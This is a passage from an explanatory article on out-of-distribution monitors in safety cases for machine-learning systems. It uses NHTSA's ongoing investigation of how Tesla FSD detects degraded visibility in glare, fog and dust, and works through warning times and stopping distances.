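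They also warn that the formula for choosing among candidate models contains the most important trade-offs, so the whole team has to agree on it. For instance, giving a missed pedestrian the same weight as a false detection will lead to a different choice of model than giving it ten times the weight.

The researchers claim to have shown sufficient evidence for the learned part of SMIRK, but only in the simulator and under the narrow conditions they chose. They also cite others who argue that accuracy figures cannot establish safety, and that there is no agreed way to decide when a safety case has dealt sufficiently with a particular concern. SMIRK is most useful as a template, since other teams can see what evidence each stage requires and where it is weak.

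### From specification to update

A monitor's alarms can also be evidence about the safety case. Hodge and colleagues follow OOD detection through the whole life of a system, and want the system to log any violation of its requirements that would invalidate the safety argument. Suppose a safety case assumes dense fog in one of every 500 hours, but the fleet's monitors report it in one of every 50. The estimated risk from fog is then too low by a factor of ten, even if there hasn't been an accident yet.

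OOD detection is also useful before release. The specification defines the operational design domain and therefore what counts as outside it. During development, developers can use OOD detection as an acceptance criterion for the software. For example, they could compare newly recorded images with the training set and postpone the release if too many are unfamiliar. Testers independent of the developers then verify the model.

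Hodge and colleagues call for a monitoring strategy and an update strategy at deployment. The update strategy states what the system does immediately after an alarm, how the developers assess the alarm's importance, and how they correct the cause. Correcting the cause does not always mean adding training data. In one of their examples, a software module expects temperatures in Celsius while the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit. A mild day of 20 °C then reaches the module as 68, which is far from anything in the training data, but the right response is to repair the software.

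### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating what looks like a failure of this kind of monitor in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) since 17 October 2024. FSD is a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates but requires constant supervision. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), four cars had crashed with FSD engaged after entering areas of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the cars killed a pedestrian. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

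At first, NHTSA asked whether FSD reacted appropriately to poor visibility. By 18 March 2026, when it closed this stage of the investigation, it had narrowed the alleged defect to the "degradation detection system", the part of FSD that should recognise poor visibility and warn the driver. Tesla introduced this system in mid-2021, when it began to remove radar and rely on cameras alone.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar environments, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. So the detector and the system that should have flagged its degraded performance failed in the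 same conditions, and both relied on the same cameras.

These are NHTSA's observations about individual crashes, and a safety defect in FSD is still only alleged. The agency writes only that the data "raise concerns", and it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage of investigation. Transport Topics reported that this step could give NHTSA grounds to seek a recall. NHTSA (2026) also planned to examine six recent incidents that might be related. In October 2026, Digital Trends still described the case as an engineering analysis and put the number of vehicles now covered at 3,203,754.

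These crashes cannot be used to estimate how often the warning fails, because NHTSA selected only cases that ended badly. FSD could have recognised fog correctly a million times and still have had these nine crashes. NHTSA's count may also be too low, because Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying all such crashes uniformly.

### Tesla's reply

Tesla analysed the nine crashes and told NHTSA that an update to the degradation detection system might have affected three of them if the cars had had it at the time. That does not mean the update would have prevented those three, and it would apparently have made no difference in the other six. Tesla began to develop the update on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars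 had it.

Much of the rest is not public. Tesla asked for confidential treatment of a submission, saying that it describes FSD's capability in reduced visibility and that its release would cause substantial competitive harm. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) states that another answer has no public version. Outsiders therefore cannot check Tesla's analysis of the crashes.

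In an exchange with NHTSA about its social media posts, Tesla said that its owner's manual describes the car as not autonomous and tells drivers to remain vigilant, according to KSL's *US agency raises concerns about Tesla Full Self-Driving social media posts*. NHTSA's later questions concern whether drivers understand this. The agency suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded FSD's ability, or that they were responsible for intervening. It also asked Tesla whether several public statements are accurate, including a company post that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions".

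### How early must a warning come?

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) does not ask for a safety case, but many of its questions correspond closely to what a safety case must show about a monitor:

| What a safety case must show | What NHTSA asked Tesla for |
|---|---|
| The monitor detects hazardous states | Numbers of correct and missed detections, the cut-off value, and any conditions that FSD cannot recognise |
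| It detects them in time | The time from an obscured view to recognition, from recognition to an alert, and from the alert to disengagement |
| False alarms are tolerable | Numbers of false detections, changes made to reduce needless braking, and their effect on missed detections |
| The reaction is safe | Any braking or steering before FSD disengages, and research on how quickly drivers intervene |

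The time intervals matter because a driver needs a long warning at motorway speed. A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) covers 60 metres if its driver takes 2 seconds to start braking after the alert. Braking at 6 m/s² takes another 75 metres, so the car needs 135 metres to stop. If the system needs 1 second to recognise the fog and another half second to issue the alert, the total rises to 180 metres. If the alert came one second before impact, this driver would hit the obstacle before starting to brake.

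If fog hides everything beyond 60 metres, a system that waits until the car ahead becomes hard to recognise will always warn too late at this speed. To warn in time, a system has to react to the fog itself, while the road still looks empty. That makes false alarms more likely, because most stretches of foggy road really are empty.

A manufacturer can make false alarms less annoying by making all alarms less noticeable. In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla to explain the changes and to provide any study of how they affect drivers' ability to recognise that they must intervene. Without the chime, a driver looking out of the side window may not notice the alert.

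The driver may not be a reliable fallback either. Tesla monitors the driver's attention mainly with a cabin camera. According to Digital Trends, the owner's manual says that this monitoring does not work in poor light or when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. Low sun can therefore blind the outside cameras and, because drivers put on sunglasses, prevent the cabin camera from monitoring them. The car then needs another check, such as whether the driver's hands are on the wheel.

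Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on alert thresholds and on changes to reduce needless braking. The time intervals and the main counts of correct and false detections were still due on 12 August.

### No number for "too poor to use"

NHTSA's letter defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear and that keep the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Rain that the wipers can remove does not count. The letter sets no limit on visibility, but it asks Tesla for figures such as the greatest distance at which FSD detects objects in fog, smoke and glare compared with clear air. Federal law requires Tesla to answer, with a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, but the letter does not specify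 which answers would be acceptable.

Neither ISO 21448 nor EASA's guidance sets a loss of recall at which a detector becomes unusable. MoDALAS does, using 10% as an example. ISO 21448 aims at the absence of "unreasonable risk" and leaves developers to argue what is reasonable. EASA expects monitoring of the boundaries that the applicant has defined.

A single visibility limit, such as 60 metres, would be too strict for some vehicles and too lenient for others. Suppose that fog reduces the detection range to 60 metres and that a car brakes at 6 m/s². If the car brakes automatically half a second after detecting an obstacle, it can stop in time from 24 m/s (86 km/h). If it relies on a driver who takes 2 seconds to react, it can stop in time only from about 17 m/s (63 km/h). A regulator could instead require every vehicle to be able to stop within the distance at which it reliably detects a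 pedestrian, but would then have to define "reliably" numerically.
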